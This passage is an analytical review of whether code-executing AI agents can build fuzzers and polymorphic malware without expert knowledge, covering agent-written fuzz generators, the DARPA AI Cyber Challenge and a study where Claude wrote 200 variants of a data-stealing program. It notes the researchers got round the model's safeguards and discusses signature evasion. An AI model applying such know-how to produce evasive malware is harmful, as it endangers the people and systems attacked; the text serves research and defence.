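# Can AI agents that run code build and improve hacking tools without expert knowledge?

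## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A hacking tool is a program that helps its user find weaknesses in computer systems or get into them. Some search software for bugs, some disguise malicious code so that antivirus products do not recognise it, and some carry an exploit, which is a program or input that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. Building these tools has long been work for specialists. The author of an exploit has to know how the target program lays out its memory and which protections the exploit must bypass. The most prized exploits use a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch because the software's maker does not yet know about it.

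A language model can write program code because code is text. If a developer links the model to a computer so that it can issue commands, read the output and decide what to do next, the resulting system is called an agent, and its ability to run programs is called code execution. The claim is that an agent with code execution can build and improve hacking tools without expert knowledge. The most specific version of the claim concerns mutation, a technique that systematically alters inputs or code. According to this version, the model only has to be able to write and run scripts and doesn't need to understand mutation algorithms.

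Published versions of the claim differ on who lacks the knowledge. According to an early research abstract shared by Schneier (2024) in *AIs Hacking Websites*, an agent can attack a website without knowing the flaw beforehand. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that the methods attackers can use to strengthen an agent "rely on self-improvement, not expert knowledge", and so could help unsophisticated attackers. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, refer to the human user's lack of knowledge. An agent may know a great deal about flaws in general without knowing where a particular one is, and a user who knows nothing may be relying on a model that knows a lot.

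### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the mechanism in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools. It sends all of this to the model as one long text, the prompt. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, for example to run a command. If the reply requests a command, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message instead of a tool call.

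So the model only requests actions, and ordinary software carries them out. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to a similar product, says that without tools the model can only respond with text. In the guide's example, a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

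The claim is plausible largely because of that last step. When a script fails, the error message goes into the next prompt, and the model can correct the script without having anticipated the mistake. However, the prompt grows with every command, and each model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can process at once. Bolin notes that an agent could fill this window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, which is why Codex replaces long histories with shorter ones. The loop also does not guarantee progress, as Wei and colleagues saw when agents repeatedly issued the same useless command.

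### Two meanings of mutation

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated or altered inputs to see whether any make it fail. Altering an input is called mutation. The crudest fuzzers change characters at random. Better ones measure coverage, which is how much of the target's code each input exercises, and keep the inputs that reach new code to mutate further. Specialists have thought a lot about what to mutate and which results to keep. According to the claim, an agent does not need this knowledge. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) tests agents that write the input-generating programs themselves.

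Malware authors use the word differently, to mean altering the malicious program's own code so that copies look different but do the same thing. This is called polymorphism. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea and Tapiador, 2026) explains that its purpose is to make malware harder to detect by signatures, which are patterns taken from code that defenders have already seen.

The two kinds of mutation pose different problems for an agent. A fuzzer's success is easy to observe because the target either crashes or doesn't. Altered malware must behave as before but look different, and unchanged behaviour is hard to test automatically because a program can behave identically on every trial run and differ on the next. Good results with fuzzing are therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle polymorphism.

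### Four claims in one

The sentence "an agent can do this without expert knowledge" contains at least four separate claims:

1. A program can do the work even if the model that writes or runs it does not understand the method.
2. Feedback from a checker, an automatic test that tells the agent whether an attempt worked, can replace understanding.
3. The human user needs no expertise in computer security.
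4. Working tools add up to a working attack.

In a loose sense, a program can obviously do work whose method its operator does not understand. People can use a calculator without knowing how it computes a logarithm because an engineer built that knowledge into it. An agent that runs an existing fuzzer likewise relies on the expertise of the people who wrote it. A fair test therefore has to record which tools the agent received and who made them, and the most informative comparison is with an agent that lacks the expert-built tools.

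It is harder to establish that the model itself lacks the knowledge. Models learn from public text that includes explanations of fuzzing, so an agent that writes a working fuzzer may already have known about mutation algorithms, even if nobody supplied that knowledge for the task. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026), a security researcher who had agents write exploits, argues that searching by trial and error still requires some baseline capability, because the model must process information, react to it and choose actions that advance the search. On this view, feedback reduces how much understanding a task requires, but some is still needed.

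*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives an example in which test results help an agent improve a side-channel attack. Such an attack recovers secrets from physical traces of a computation, such as the power that a chip draws, and it normally takes considerable training. According to the survey, agents reduce the knowledge needed. It describes a system in which a model reads a description of the hardware, writes a first probing script and then refines it using statistical measures from each test. The survey bases this claim on a single system from 2023, and whoever chose the statistical measures presumably knew the field.

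Testing whether the user needs expertise requires experiments with people, or records of real attackers whose skills investigators could judge. To test whether tools together make up an attack, researchers have two main kinds of test bed. A capture-the-flag task is a security exercise in which the player finds a hidden string, the flag, in a vulnerable system or file. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks, where the attacker has to get through several machines in sequence. Capture-the-flag tasks need few resources and are easy to score, but most of them isolate one skill. They can still be hard for beginners, which Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, blame on complicated tools and opaque ways of working.

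Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that the step from tools to a whole attack matters less than it seems. It says early evaluations overlooked progress on single steps because they tested whether a model could carry out an intrusion from start to finish. A model that speeds up the hardest step already lowers the cost and expertise an attack requires, even if a human directs the operation. This seems right about the danger, but it does not show that someone without expertise, the person the claim is about, can direct the operation.

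### A thousand altered dates

A harmless example shows what the script's author has to know. Suppose a small Python program reads dates such as 2026-03-07 and prints the name of the month. It subtracts one from the month number and looks up the result in a list of twelve names. It never checks that the month number is between 1 and 12.

The tester's script starts from that valid date, picks one of the eight digits at random, replaces it with a random digit from 0 to 9 and passes the result to the program. If the program crashes, the script logs the input. It repeats this process a thousand times, starting from the valid date each time.

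There are eighty equally likely alterations (eight positions, ten digits). Nine of them change the month to 13, 23, 33 and so on up to 93, which are past the end of the list and crash the program. A thousand runs should log about 112 crashes and take about a second. Whoever wrote the script knew what a valid date looks like, how to change a character, how to start another program and how to detect that it has crashed. Nothing in the script refers to months or lists. The computer generated the random numbers, repeated the runs and reported the crashes.

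*AutoSafeCoder* (2024), a defensive system, follows the same pattern. A language model proposes the starting inputs, and a routine alters them at random according to their data type. The exit code (a number that a program returns when it ends) shows whether an input caused a crash, and the crashing inputs go back to another agent, which repairs the code. *ATLANTIS* (2025) also revises the code that generates the inputs. Its agents write Python scripts that produce test inputs, an engine runs the scripts continuously, and one agent reads scores such as coverage and error rate and proposes better scripts.

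The date example also shows the limits of checking only for crashes. One alteration in eighty changes the month to 00. Subtracting one gives −1, which in Python means the last item in the list, so the program prints "December". That is a bug too, but the script doesn't log it because the program doesn't crash. The log also doesn't show that all 112 crashes have the same cause, or whether an attacker could use it, though in this case an attacker could do little with it. Getting from a list of crashes to an exploit takes further work, and a crash detector gives no feedback on that work.

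### What retrying is worth

The case for feedback over understanding rests on some simple arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose that a checker always recognises success. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.05 and n = 50, this comes to about 92%. An agent that fails 95% of its attempts will usually look incompetent to someone who watches only one, but it will nearly always succeed at least once in 50.

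Retrying helps even more with long chains. If a task has 32 steps (the length of one simulated network attack on which researchers test agents) and each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 19% of the time (0.95^32). If the agent can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens once in 400 cases, and the chain succeeds about 92% of the time. This takes fewer than two extra attempts on average. Without a checker at each step, the agent would have to restart the entire chain, and it would need about twelve complete runs to reach the same 92%. Success on long tasks therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can detect errors early.

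Wei and colleagues measured such gains on hacking tasks. They ran an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, in an existing scaffold on 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. The agent solved 58% of them on average in a single run. The researchers then gave it eight hours on one graphics processor, worth less than $36, and no outside hints. They tried several ways of using that time: more attempts, longer attempts, training on its own successful runs, and having the model revise its instructions after each failure. Success rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, and revising the instructions worked best. This is decent evidence that feedback can replace outside help on small, self-contained problems. However, the tasks were at high-school level, and experts on agents had designed the methods for improving the agent.

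### Where the arithmetic fails

Attempts are seldom independent. The formula assumes that every task is equally hard, so an agent that fails has the same chance of success on its next attempt. Suppose instead that the agent has a 10% chance per attempt on half of the tasks and cannot solve the other half. The average is still 5%, but after fifty attempts the agent has solved about 50% of the tasks, not 92%, and further attempts solve almost no more. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) documents this effect on mathematics problems. A model that solved an average problem 27% of the time should have solved 96% of them within ten tries. The measured rates gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helped less than one might hope, since it tended to fail on the same problems. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, and there is no obvious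 reason why they shouldn't, the tasks that stay unsolved after many attempts are the ones that reveal a lack of understanding.

The checker may also be wrong, or there may be none. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study of repeated attempts, found that the chance of having a correct answer somewhere in the pile kept rising, while *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) also reported that the usual ways of picking it out levelled off at around 100 samples. Iyengar gives a formula for the case where the system submits a random answer from among those that the checker accepts. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. The chance of submitting a correct answer after n attempts is

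(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n),

which can never exceed a/s. Take the 5% agent again, with a checker that passes every correct attempt and only one wrong attempt in twenty. That sounds like a good checker. But wrong attempts are so much more common that they make up nearly half of what it accepts, and the ceiling is about 51%.

Wei and colleagues hold that cybersecurity tasks come with perfect checkers built in, and this is fair for many of them. For example, a program can check whether a submitted flag is the right string. Heelan makes the same point about exploits, which let their user do something the target should not allow. An exploit can be tested by running it and checking whether that action has become possible. Other attacker goals have no such test, because no program can determine whether a stolen document was worth stealing, or whether an administrator has noticed the intruder and is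 quietly watching.

Finally, some failures rule out another attempt. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that the attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own machine, from environments that retain the effects of earlier actions, such as a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords. They set the number of attempts to one for the second kind. Heelan makes nearly the same distinction. An agent can search for an exploit offline and use it later, but an agent moving through a live network has to search where an opponent can see it, and one wrong action can end the operation.

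Real cases probably lie between unlimited retries and none. If each failed attempt has a one-in-ten chance of ending the operation, the agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 34% chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts. In the 32-step chain with one retry per step, the chance of completing the chain falls from 92% to about 43% if half of all failures bring in the defenders. Heelan suggested in January 2026 that companies successfully selling agents to run live production systems, where a wrong command can also be irreversible, would be indirect evidence that agents could handle such settings.

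### How much the human does

An agent's success is weak evidence about the user's expertise unless we know what the user did. Three degrees of autonomy matter here. At the lowest, the model answers questions and the human does everything else. In the middle, the agent carries out a task while a human approves or corrects its steps. At the highest, the agent chooses and carries out the steps without a human.

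Researchers have proposed finer scales of autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the scale for self-driving cars to security tools, with six levels from no tools to full autonomy. The numbers do not match between scales, so "Level 3" is ambiguous unless the scale is named.

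Autonomy is also distinct from ability. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one left alone with a simple job has a lot. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds the same distinction into a governance scheme, in which an assessment of what an agent can do informs but does not determine how much autonomy it receives. In Anthropic's coding agent, the user can switch with one keystroke between a mode that asks before every file edit and shell command and a mode in which an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones.

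Supervised work is the hardest to interpret when testing the claim about expertise. A specialist who reads each proposed command and rejects the foolish ones contributes a lot of knowledge without writing any code, whereas a novice would approve every command. Many results come from fully autonomous runs, which avoid this problem. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) placed 39 of 47 offensive agent systems at Level 3 of its own scale, and most of the 47 operated without human approval. Many of those agents worked inside sandboxes, closed environments where mistakes do no harm and the agent can try again immediately.

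## Agents that write their own bug-finding programs

If feedback can replace understanding anywhere, it should be in fuzzing, where retries are private and take few resources, and success is easy to test. Several experiments since 2025 come close to testing this. In these experiments, a language model wrote a part of the fuzzer that normally takes a specialist, and researchers compared the result with human work or with older automatic methods.

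### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs. It picks one, alters it at random (for example, by flipping a bit or deleting a block of bytes) and runs the target program on the result. Extra code inside the target records which branches the run took. A branch is one of the ways a program can continue after it checks a condition. If the run took a branch that no input in the pool has reached, the fuzzer adds the altered input to the pool. Otherwise it discards the input and tries again.

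A fuzzer needs far fewer tries if it saves each input that reaches a new branch. For example, files in the BZip2 compression format begin with the letters BZh. Suppose a program checks these letters one at a time and rejects the file at the first wrong one. Three random bytes will match about once in 16.8 million tries. Now suppose the fuzzer starts each try from its latest saved input and changes one of the three bytes, chosen at random, to one of 256 random values. It gets the next letter right about once in 768 tries, and it saves that input because each correct letter opens a new branch. Finding all three letters then takes about 2,300 tries on average.

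The trick fails if the program compares all three letters at once, because a partly correct header then doesn't reach a new branch. Many formats have such conditions, and some are much harder to meet by chance. For example, a compiler rejects most randomly altered programs before its deeper code runs.

Experts used to fill this gap. They chose good starting inputs and wrote harnesses, small programs that pass each input to the functions under test. For complicated formats, they also wrote generators, which build valid inputs from scratch, or alteration rules, which turn one valid input into another. This can take a lot of code. *ELFUZZ* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) reports that CSmith, a generator of test programs for C compilers, has 80,000 lines, and *Mut4All* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a compiler fuzzer that needs more than 8,000 lines for 13 alteration rules. People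 can also help while the fuzzer is running. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 papers on human involvement in fuzzing and notes that automated fuzzers rarely show why they are stuck.

A common compromise is to combine a simple human-written generator with coverage guidance. The generator takes its random choices from a string of bytes, and the fuzzer mutates that string, so each change produces another well-formed input.

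### A generator for each target

Vikram, at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether an agent could write generators good enough to make the mutation unnecessary. His system, Gentoo, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a terminal, the target's source code and instructions for a fuzzing tool. The agent wrote a generator, tried it in two-minute sessions, looked at the resulting inputs and revised its code, all within an hour. A generator cost between $7.54 and $12.84 on average, depending on the version of Gentoo.

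The targets were seven Java libraries, including a JSON parser, a JavaScript interpreter and a compiler. Three versions of Gentoo each made five attempts at every target. Of these 105 attempts, 101 produced a generator that compiled. Each generator then ran for three hours with coverage guidance and three hours without. The human-written generators came from earlier research.

On four of the seven targets, at least one version reached significantly higher branch coverage than the human generator. The best version's lead ranged from 2% on the compiler to 148% on a BZip2 library. The 31% lead on Rhino, the JavaScript interpreter, is better evidence than the 148% lead, because the human generator for BZip2 produced purely random bytes. On Rhino, the agent read the source code, found rarely used JavaScript features that the human generator never produced, and wrote code to produce them.

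The agent did badly on BCEL, a library that handles compiled Java programs. All three versions of its generator covered 54% less code than the human one, even though they ran more than six times as fast. The human author had used the library's own functions to build valid files. The agent had the source code for those functions but wrote the files byte by byte instead, and the library rejected many of them early.

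Turning on coverage guidance raised the coverage of the human-written generators by 40% on average, with significant gains on all seven targets. For the three versions of Gentoo, the average changes were −0.1%, +0.8% and +2.0%, with no significant change on any target. BZip2 shows why. With the random-byte generator, the fuzzer had to discover the BZh header and the structures after it by mutation, and guidance more than tripled coverage. The agent's generator wrote the header and the rest of the structure into every file, so the fuzzer had little left to discover.

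There could still be a small benefit despite the non-significant result, because each of the five runs used a different agent-written generator and the variation between them could hide it. But the averages make a large benefit unlikely.

### First draft or feedback?

Two versions of Gentoo gave the agent more than general statistics. They listed the conditions in the target that mattered most and, after each session, reported how many saved inputs had gone each way. One version had the agent choose the conditions by reading the code. The other ranked them by calculation. For a branch b, let R(b) be the blocks of code that the program can reach from b, and D(b) the blocks that it can reach only by way of b. The score is the number of blocks in both sets:

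dom(b) = |R(b) ∩ D(b)|.

A high score means that a lot of code can't be reached until an input takes that branch. In the compiler, for example, 822 saved inputs reached a check on the plus operator. Only 24 of them took the branch for adding two lists whose elements had different types, although that branch had four times as much code behind it as the ordinary one. The agent can see from such a report exactly what to add.

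The extra feedback improved coverage in 74% of runs, and the typical gain over the first draft was 11% or 12%. But the plain version, without this feedback, reached roughly the same coverage as the other two. Vikram concludes that the first draft accounts for most of the gain. This is some evidence that agents don't succeed here mainly by trial and error, though even the plain agent could test and revise its work.

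Feedback sometimes made results worse, as it did in three of five runs with the calculated ranking on a JavaScript compiler. The agent detected that the important conditions had no coverage and tried to get more of its test programs to compile by making them shorter and simpler. This reduced their variety and lowered coverage.

### A weak model with a strong selection rule

Chen and colleagues relied far more on feedback. Their system, ELFuzz, uses CodeLlama-13B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), only to edit the code of fuzzers. The model fills in missing lines, completes a fuzzer that has been cut short or joins halves of two fuzzers. An ordinary program runs the edited fuzzers, keeps the ten best and returns them for more editing. ELFuzz is not strictly an agent, because the model issues no commands and sees no results. The process starts from a fuzzer that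 prints random text and goes through 50 rounds of 200 variants, which took up to two and a half days on one graphics processor.

To choose survivors, ELFuzz looks for the ten fuzzers that together cover the most code. Ranking fuzzers by their individual coverage could discard one that reaches code the others miss. When the researchers kept the top ten by individual coverage instead, coverage fell by between 6.6% and 62.5%, depending on the target. Removing any one of the model's three ways of editing reduced coverage by at most 26.2%. The most important component was therefore the selection rule, which human specialists had designed.

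On seven programs, the inputs ELFuzz generated in ten minutes covered more code than those from any rival method, including three that used grammars written by experts. Its largest lead over the runner-up was 434.8%, on cvc5, a program that solves logic problems. The researchers then gave the inputs to AFL++, a conventional mutation-based fuzzer, for 24 hours. On the database SQLite, ELFuzz's inputs triggered 216.7% more planted bugs than those from one rival method. On JSON and regular expressions, which have simple formats, mutation gradually brought the rival methods up to similar coverage.

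A two-week campaign against cvc5, with 30 copies of AFL++ running in parallel, found five new bugs. According to the abstract, three are exploitable, but two of the five only make the program loop forever. Two others involve invalid pointers, and the researchers had not confirmed whether an attacker could use them to take control.

According to Chen and colleagues, ELFuzz needs a model that learned something about the target in training, so that it can guess the target's input format. The prompt adds a short hint. Researchers who test models normally worry that the answers were in the training data, but the team writes that for ELFuzz this is "exactly what we need." The team expects ELFuzz to have trouble with proprietary software that has little public documentation, and with binary formats, which training sets usually leave out.

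### Alteration rules from old bug reports

Mut4All, built by Wang and colleagues, has GPT-4o write the mutation rules themselves. The model reads an old compiler bug report, identifies the language feature that triggered the bug, and proposes a rule that introduces similar code into other programs. It then writes the rule as code and repairs it using error messages, for up to ten rounds. One rule, based on a report about how the Rust compiler arranges data in memory, replaces a single value with a pair of values of the same type. This rule exposed a new crash.

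The system produced 722 working rules for Rust and C++ from 1,000 reports, at about $0.08 per rule. The researchers later added 400 reports, applied all the resulting rules to four widely used compilers, and reported 100 bugs. Developers confirmed 61 as new and had fixed 35 of those. Another 18 were duplicates, and 19 remained unconfirmed.

People supplied ten example rules per language, code templates and the fuzzing loop, and they checked every suspected bug before reporting it. The researchers used the examples to train the model further, but this made little difference, since the system still produced 698 working rules without that training. The old bug reports mattered much more. The full system reproduced 57 confirmed crashes, compared with 33 without the step that repairs rules from error messages and 18 without the step that learns from bug reports.

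Mut4All also shows that higher coverage does not always mean finding more bugs. Raising the number of reports from 500 to 700 per language increased coverage on all four compilers but led to no additional confirmed bugs.

### Where the knowledge went

These experiments support the narrow claim about mutation fairly well. Gentoo's agent didn't need a mutation algorithm, and its generators hardly benefited when the researchers supplied one. But a generator that writes a valid BZip2 file contains a lot of knowledge about BZip2. The agent could read some of it in the source code and may have learned the rest in training. Vikram can't rule out that the model had seen the libraries before, though none of the generators sampled exactly matched the logic of the human-written ones. Testing agents on an unpublished format, with and without the source code, would help separate what they learn from the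 code from what they already knew.

A specialist no longer has to encode the format by hand, because that knowledge is now in the model and the code it writes. But people still contributed more than the low prices suggest. The designers of these experiments, none of whom were novices, chose fuzzing as the method, picked the targets and set the measure of success.

Gentoo's main results are about code coverage. Vikram notes that reaching code is necessary for finding a bug in it but doesn't guarantee finding one. Even when a bug causes a crash, turning that crash into an exploit takes further work.

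### The AI Cyber Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US military, ran a much larger test called the AI Cyber Challenge. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *SoK*. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to submit an input that made the software crash or otherwise misbehave.

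The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost per completed task was about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models and the rest, more than three quarters, on ordinary computing.

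Most teams combined models with fuzzers. Models wrote scripts that generated starting inputs for the fuzzer, or inputs to get it past a condition where it was stuck. They also tried to trigger suspected flaws directly, and the inputs from failed attempts could still give the fuzzer useful starting points. Some teams also used the fuzzer's coverage and its best inputs to guide the model. Two teams used models only to assist fuzzing.

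Theori, a security company that came third, relied more on AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that Theori researcher Tyler Nighswander told reporters the system would still work without its non-AI part. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, had its specialists break the work into small steps and avoided the most expensive models. The rankings don't show which approach finds more bugs, because a repair earned three times as many points as a proof and the teams differed in many other ways.

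More than 90% of the code in FuzzingBrain, a finalist built by a team of academics, was "vibe-coded", meaning that people described what they wanted and a model wrote it. This is good evidence that a model can write most of a serious bug-finding system, but poor evidence about what novices could do with one, because the people who wrote the descriptions were researchers who had devised 23 separate strategies for the models to follow.

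The organisers also removed one of the hardest jobs by supplying build tools and harnesses for every scored challenge. They provided 301 harnesses in total and did not score five challenges that lacked them. The final therefore shows what autonomous systems can do when they are given build tools and harnesses.

The teams have since moved on to software in everyday use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite. This took further engineering, because the systems had to accept a wider range of inputs and write reports that people could read. For the software inside medical devices, which usually comes without source code, Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system.

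## How much a language model varies the malware it writes

Long before language models existed, malware authors could vary their code without understanding the method. In the early 1990s, they could attach a ready-made mutation engine to a virus, and each new copy would look different.

### Mutation engines of the 1990s

A simple virus copies itself exactly, so a scanner can find it by searching files for its signature. According to Symantec's 1996 white paper *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, virus writers then began encrypting each copy with a different key. The short routine that decrypted the virus stayed the same, so scanners began to search for that routine. To get around this, a mutation engine writes a new decryption routine for every copy.

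In January 1992, a Bulgarian virus author who called himself Dark Avenger released such an engine for others to use. It came with the source code of a simple virus and instructions for linking the engine to a virus, according to *1992 Michelangelo*, part of a history by the antivirus company Dr. Solomon Software. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian 'Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* (1992) reports that he also included the number of an electronic bulletin board for technical support. Users had to be able to follow the instructions, but they didn't have to know how the engine worked.

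The engine caused trouble at first. Ször and Ferrie, in *Hunting For Metamorphic*, recall tests in which most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. Researchers expected a flood of new viruses, but according to *1992 Michelangelo*, virus authors soon realised that a scanner that detected one virus built with the engine would detect the others fairly easily, and only a dozen or two viruses used it. Because Dark Avenger had shared his engine, defenders also had a single engine to study.

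Kits that produced complete viruses followed in August 1992. They let anyone who could use a computer write a virus, and within a year people had created dozens. By mid-1996, researchers had identified 50 mutation engines. Symantec estimated that about 5% of the more than 8,000 known viruses were polymorphic, but knew of only 20 of these that were spreading among users. So people without expertise could make polymorphic viruses thirty years ago, but this mattered less than one might have feared.

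### Different code, same behaviour

Defenders eventually found a general way to counter mutation engines by running the suspect program in a simulated computer, isolated from the real one. A polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can do anything else, and the scanner can then search the decrypted code for an ordinary signature. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, judged that this method could detect the most sophisticated of these viruses cost-effectively, while traditional scanning could not.

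Some later viruses, which specialists call metamorphic, rewrote their whole program in each generation, so they had no constant code to reveal. Hortea and Tapiador use "polymorphism" for both this kind and the earlier one, since a language model can write the entire program from scratch each time.

Even when its code varies, a program has to do its job. For example, one backup program might list all the files in a folder and then copy them, while another copies each file as it finds it. Their code may have little in common, but both open the same files and write the same contents to the backup disk, so anyone watching the disk sees nearly the same thing.

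Writing varied code that still worked used to be slow. Ször and Ferrie note that a new polymorphic virus could take its author weeks or months to write, and that bugs often kept it from spreading. A language model could change this if its versions differ enough and still work.

### Two hundred versions of one program

Hortea and Tapiador had Claude Opus 4.6 write a data-stealing program in four parts. The first finds certain files, the second encrypts them, the third sends them to a server, and the fourth combines the other three into a working program. The model wrote 100 versions from instructions that didn't mention variation. It wrote another 100 after the researchers told it to differ from earlier versions and gave it a summary of those versions' design choices.

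A second instance of the model wrote tests for each of the first three parts. An ordinary program ran the tests and returned any errors to the instance writing the code. That program alone checked the complete malware. It ran the malware against a dummy server on the same machine, decrypted what arrived and compared it byte for byte with the original files. All 200 versions passed, so the measured variation comes from working code.

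To compare two versions, the researchers turned each one into a tree that represents the structure of its code. They then counted the smallest number of changes (adding, deleting or replacing a node) that turns one tree into the other, and divided by the size of the larger tree:

structural distance = changes needed ÷ nodes in the larger tree.

Identical structures have a distance of 0. If the larger tree has 200 nodes, a distance of 0.38 means 76 changes. With 100 versions there are 4,950 pairs to compare, and these were the averages:

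| Part of the program | Variation not mentioned | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Encryption | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Sending | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Joining the parts | 0.085 | 0.38 |

The first three parts varied a good deal even when the model wasn't asked to vary them, and asking added little to the average variation. Asking made a large difference only to the joining part, for which the model otherwise used almost the same template every time.

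But the averages understate the effect. Without the request, 89 of the 100 encryption parts belonged to a single family of designs. With it, each had its own design, and even the most similar pair differed by 0.26. The average distance rose by only 0.05 because programs with much the same design can still differ a lot in layout.

The encryption parts also show that the model supplied domain expertise, which the user of such a system may lack. In the first set, 22 of these parts included a textbook precaution against a known weakness in one cipher, although nobody had asked for it.

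### Few retries, low cost

A program that works at the first attempt takes seven calls to the model, four to write the parts and three to write tests. Programs took an average of 7.5 calls when the instructions did not mention variation and 7.9 when they did. In the first set, 79 of the 100 programs needed no extra calls, compared with 63 in the second. Encryption caused the most failures in both sets.

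Feedback played a small role. In the first set, the model made only 19 more calls to write code than the minimum of 400. As with the agent-written fuzzers, most of the success came from the first draft. Testing still helped by catching the minority of versions that didn't work.

Each validated program cost $0.41 in the first set and $0.73 in the second. These prices include a caching discount, which the provider gives on text it has already processed. At list prices, the figures are $0.44 and $1.16. The true costs were probably somewhat higher. The calls in the cost breakdown add up to exactly the number that wrote code, so the breakdown appears to leave out the calls that wrote tests. It also leaves out the researchers' time.

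That time matters for the claim about expertise because the researchers spent it dividing the program into parts, specifying how the parts should connect, deciding what the tests had to check and getting round the model's safeguards. They also told the model which aspects of the code to vary, because in early trials a general request for something different often produced encryption that could not be reversed. A user without expertise would have had to get this pipeline from someone else, much as virus writers got their engine from Dark Avenger.

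The choice of programming language may also have increased the variation. The researchers picked Lua partly because it has few built-in functions, so the model had to write more of the code itself.

### What one signature catches

The researchers searched for signatures, which were sequences of up to ten code elements that recurred across versions, and ignored sequences made up entirely of the language's standard vocabulary. One signature was always enough to detect every version of the sending part and the joining part, but not always for the other two parts, although the abstract reports that a single signature detects every version. Encryption needed up to three signatures in the first set and up to two in the second, and file-finding needed up to two in the second.

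The abstract's claim still holds for complete programs, since each one contains a joining part that the single signature would catch, but it is too optimistic for a defender who recovers only the encryption part.

The code stays constant where one part loads another and passes data to it. Hortea and Tapiador conclude that the model treats these connections as fixed, and they call its variation "wide but shallow". However, their instructions specified how the parts had to connect, so the constancy reflects the experiment's design at least as much as it reflects the model.

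The 100% figure is also an upper bound, because the researchers chose the best signature after seeing all 100 versions. A defender often has to start from one sample and guess which pieces will recur.

The abstract also claims that telling the model to write different versions makes them hard to sort into families. Analysts sort malware into families so that they don't have to examine every sample from scratch. The claim holds for the joining part, where a sorting algorithm placed all of the first 100 versions in a group but left 90% of the second 100 without one. For the file-finding part, the request made little difference, as the share without a group rose only from 91% to 93%. The sending part had the opposite result to the one the abstract suggests, with the share falling from 81% to 2%.

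That fall makes the change look larger than it was, because the researchers chose the similarity threshold separately for each set, and the threshold for the second set of sending parts was seven times as loose. The average distance between versions barely changed.

Hortea and Tapiador also used a machine-learning model that compares what pieces of code appear to do. When Claude was told to make its versions differ, this model put all versions of a part into one group for three of the four parts. They regard this as a problem for defenders, who could not tell the versions apart. It could equally help defenders, who mainly want to recognise a new version as a relative of a known one, but only if harmless programs fell outside the group.

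### Models too weak to benefit from testing

The researchers also tried seven small open-weight models, with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, on the file-finding part alone. The five smallest never produced a working version. The model with 500 million parameters succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, and the largest succeeded in 126 of 2,480, or 5.1%.

A test loop can't make up for a model that is too weak, because a test can only pick out successes that occur. With a 5.1% success rate, the largest model would need about twenty attempts for each working version of this one part. That is tolerable if each attempt takes few resources, but the smaller models would produce no working versions to select. Claude, by contrast, needed 108 calls to write 100 working versions of the same part when its instructions didn't mention variation.

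The largest of the small models scored higher than Claude on variation, with an average structural distance of 0.45 on the file-finding part. Hortea and Tapiador attribute this to broken code, such as ordinary prose in the middle of a program and calls to functions that don't exist. A high distance is only meaningful if the code works, and such code seems unlikely to have passed a functional test, so either the tests for the small models were lenient or the comparison included failed attempts.

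The abstract generalizes this result to "current open-weights architectures", which goes too far. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is tiny by 2026 standards, and the study provides no evidence about open-weight models twenty or more times that size.

### The behaviour that stays the same

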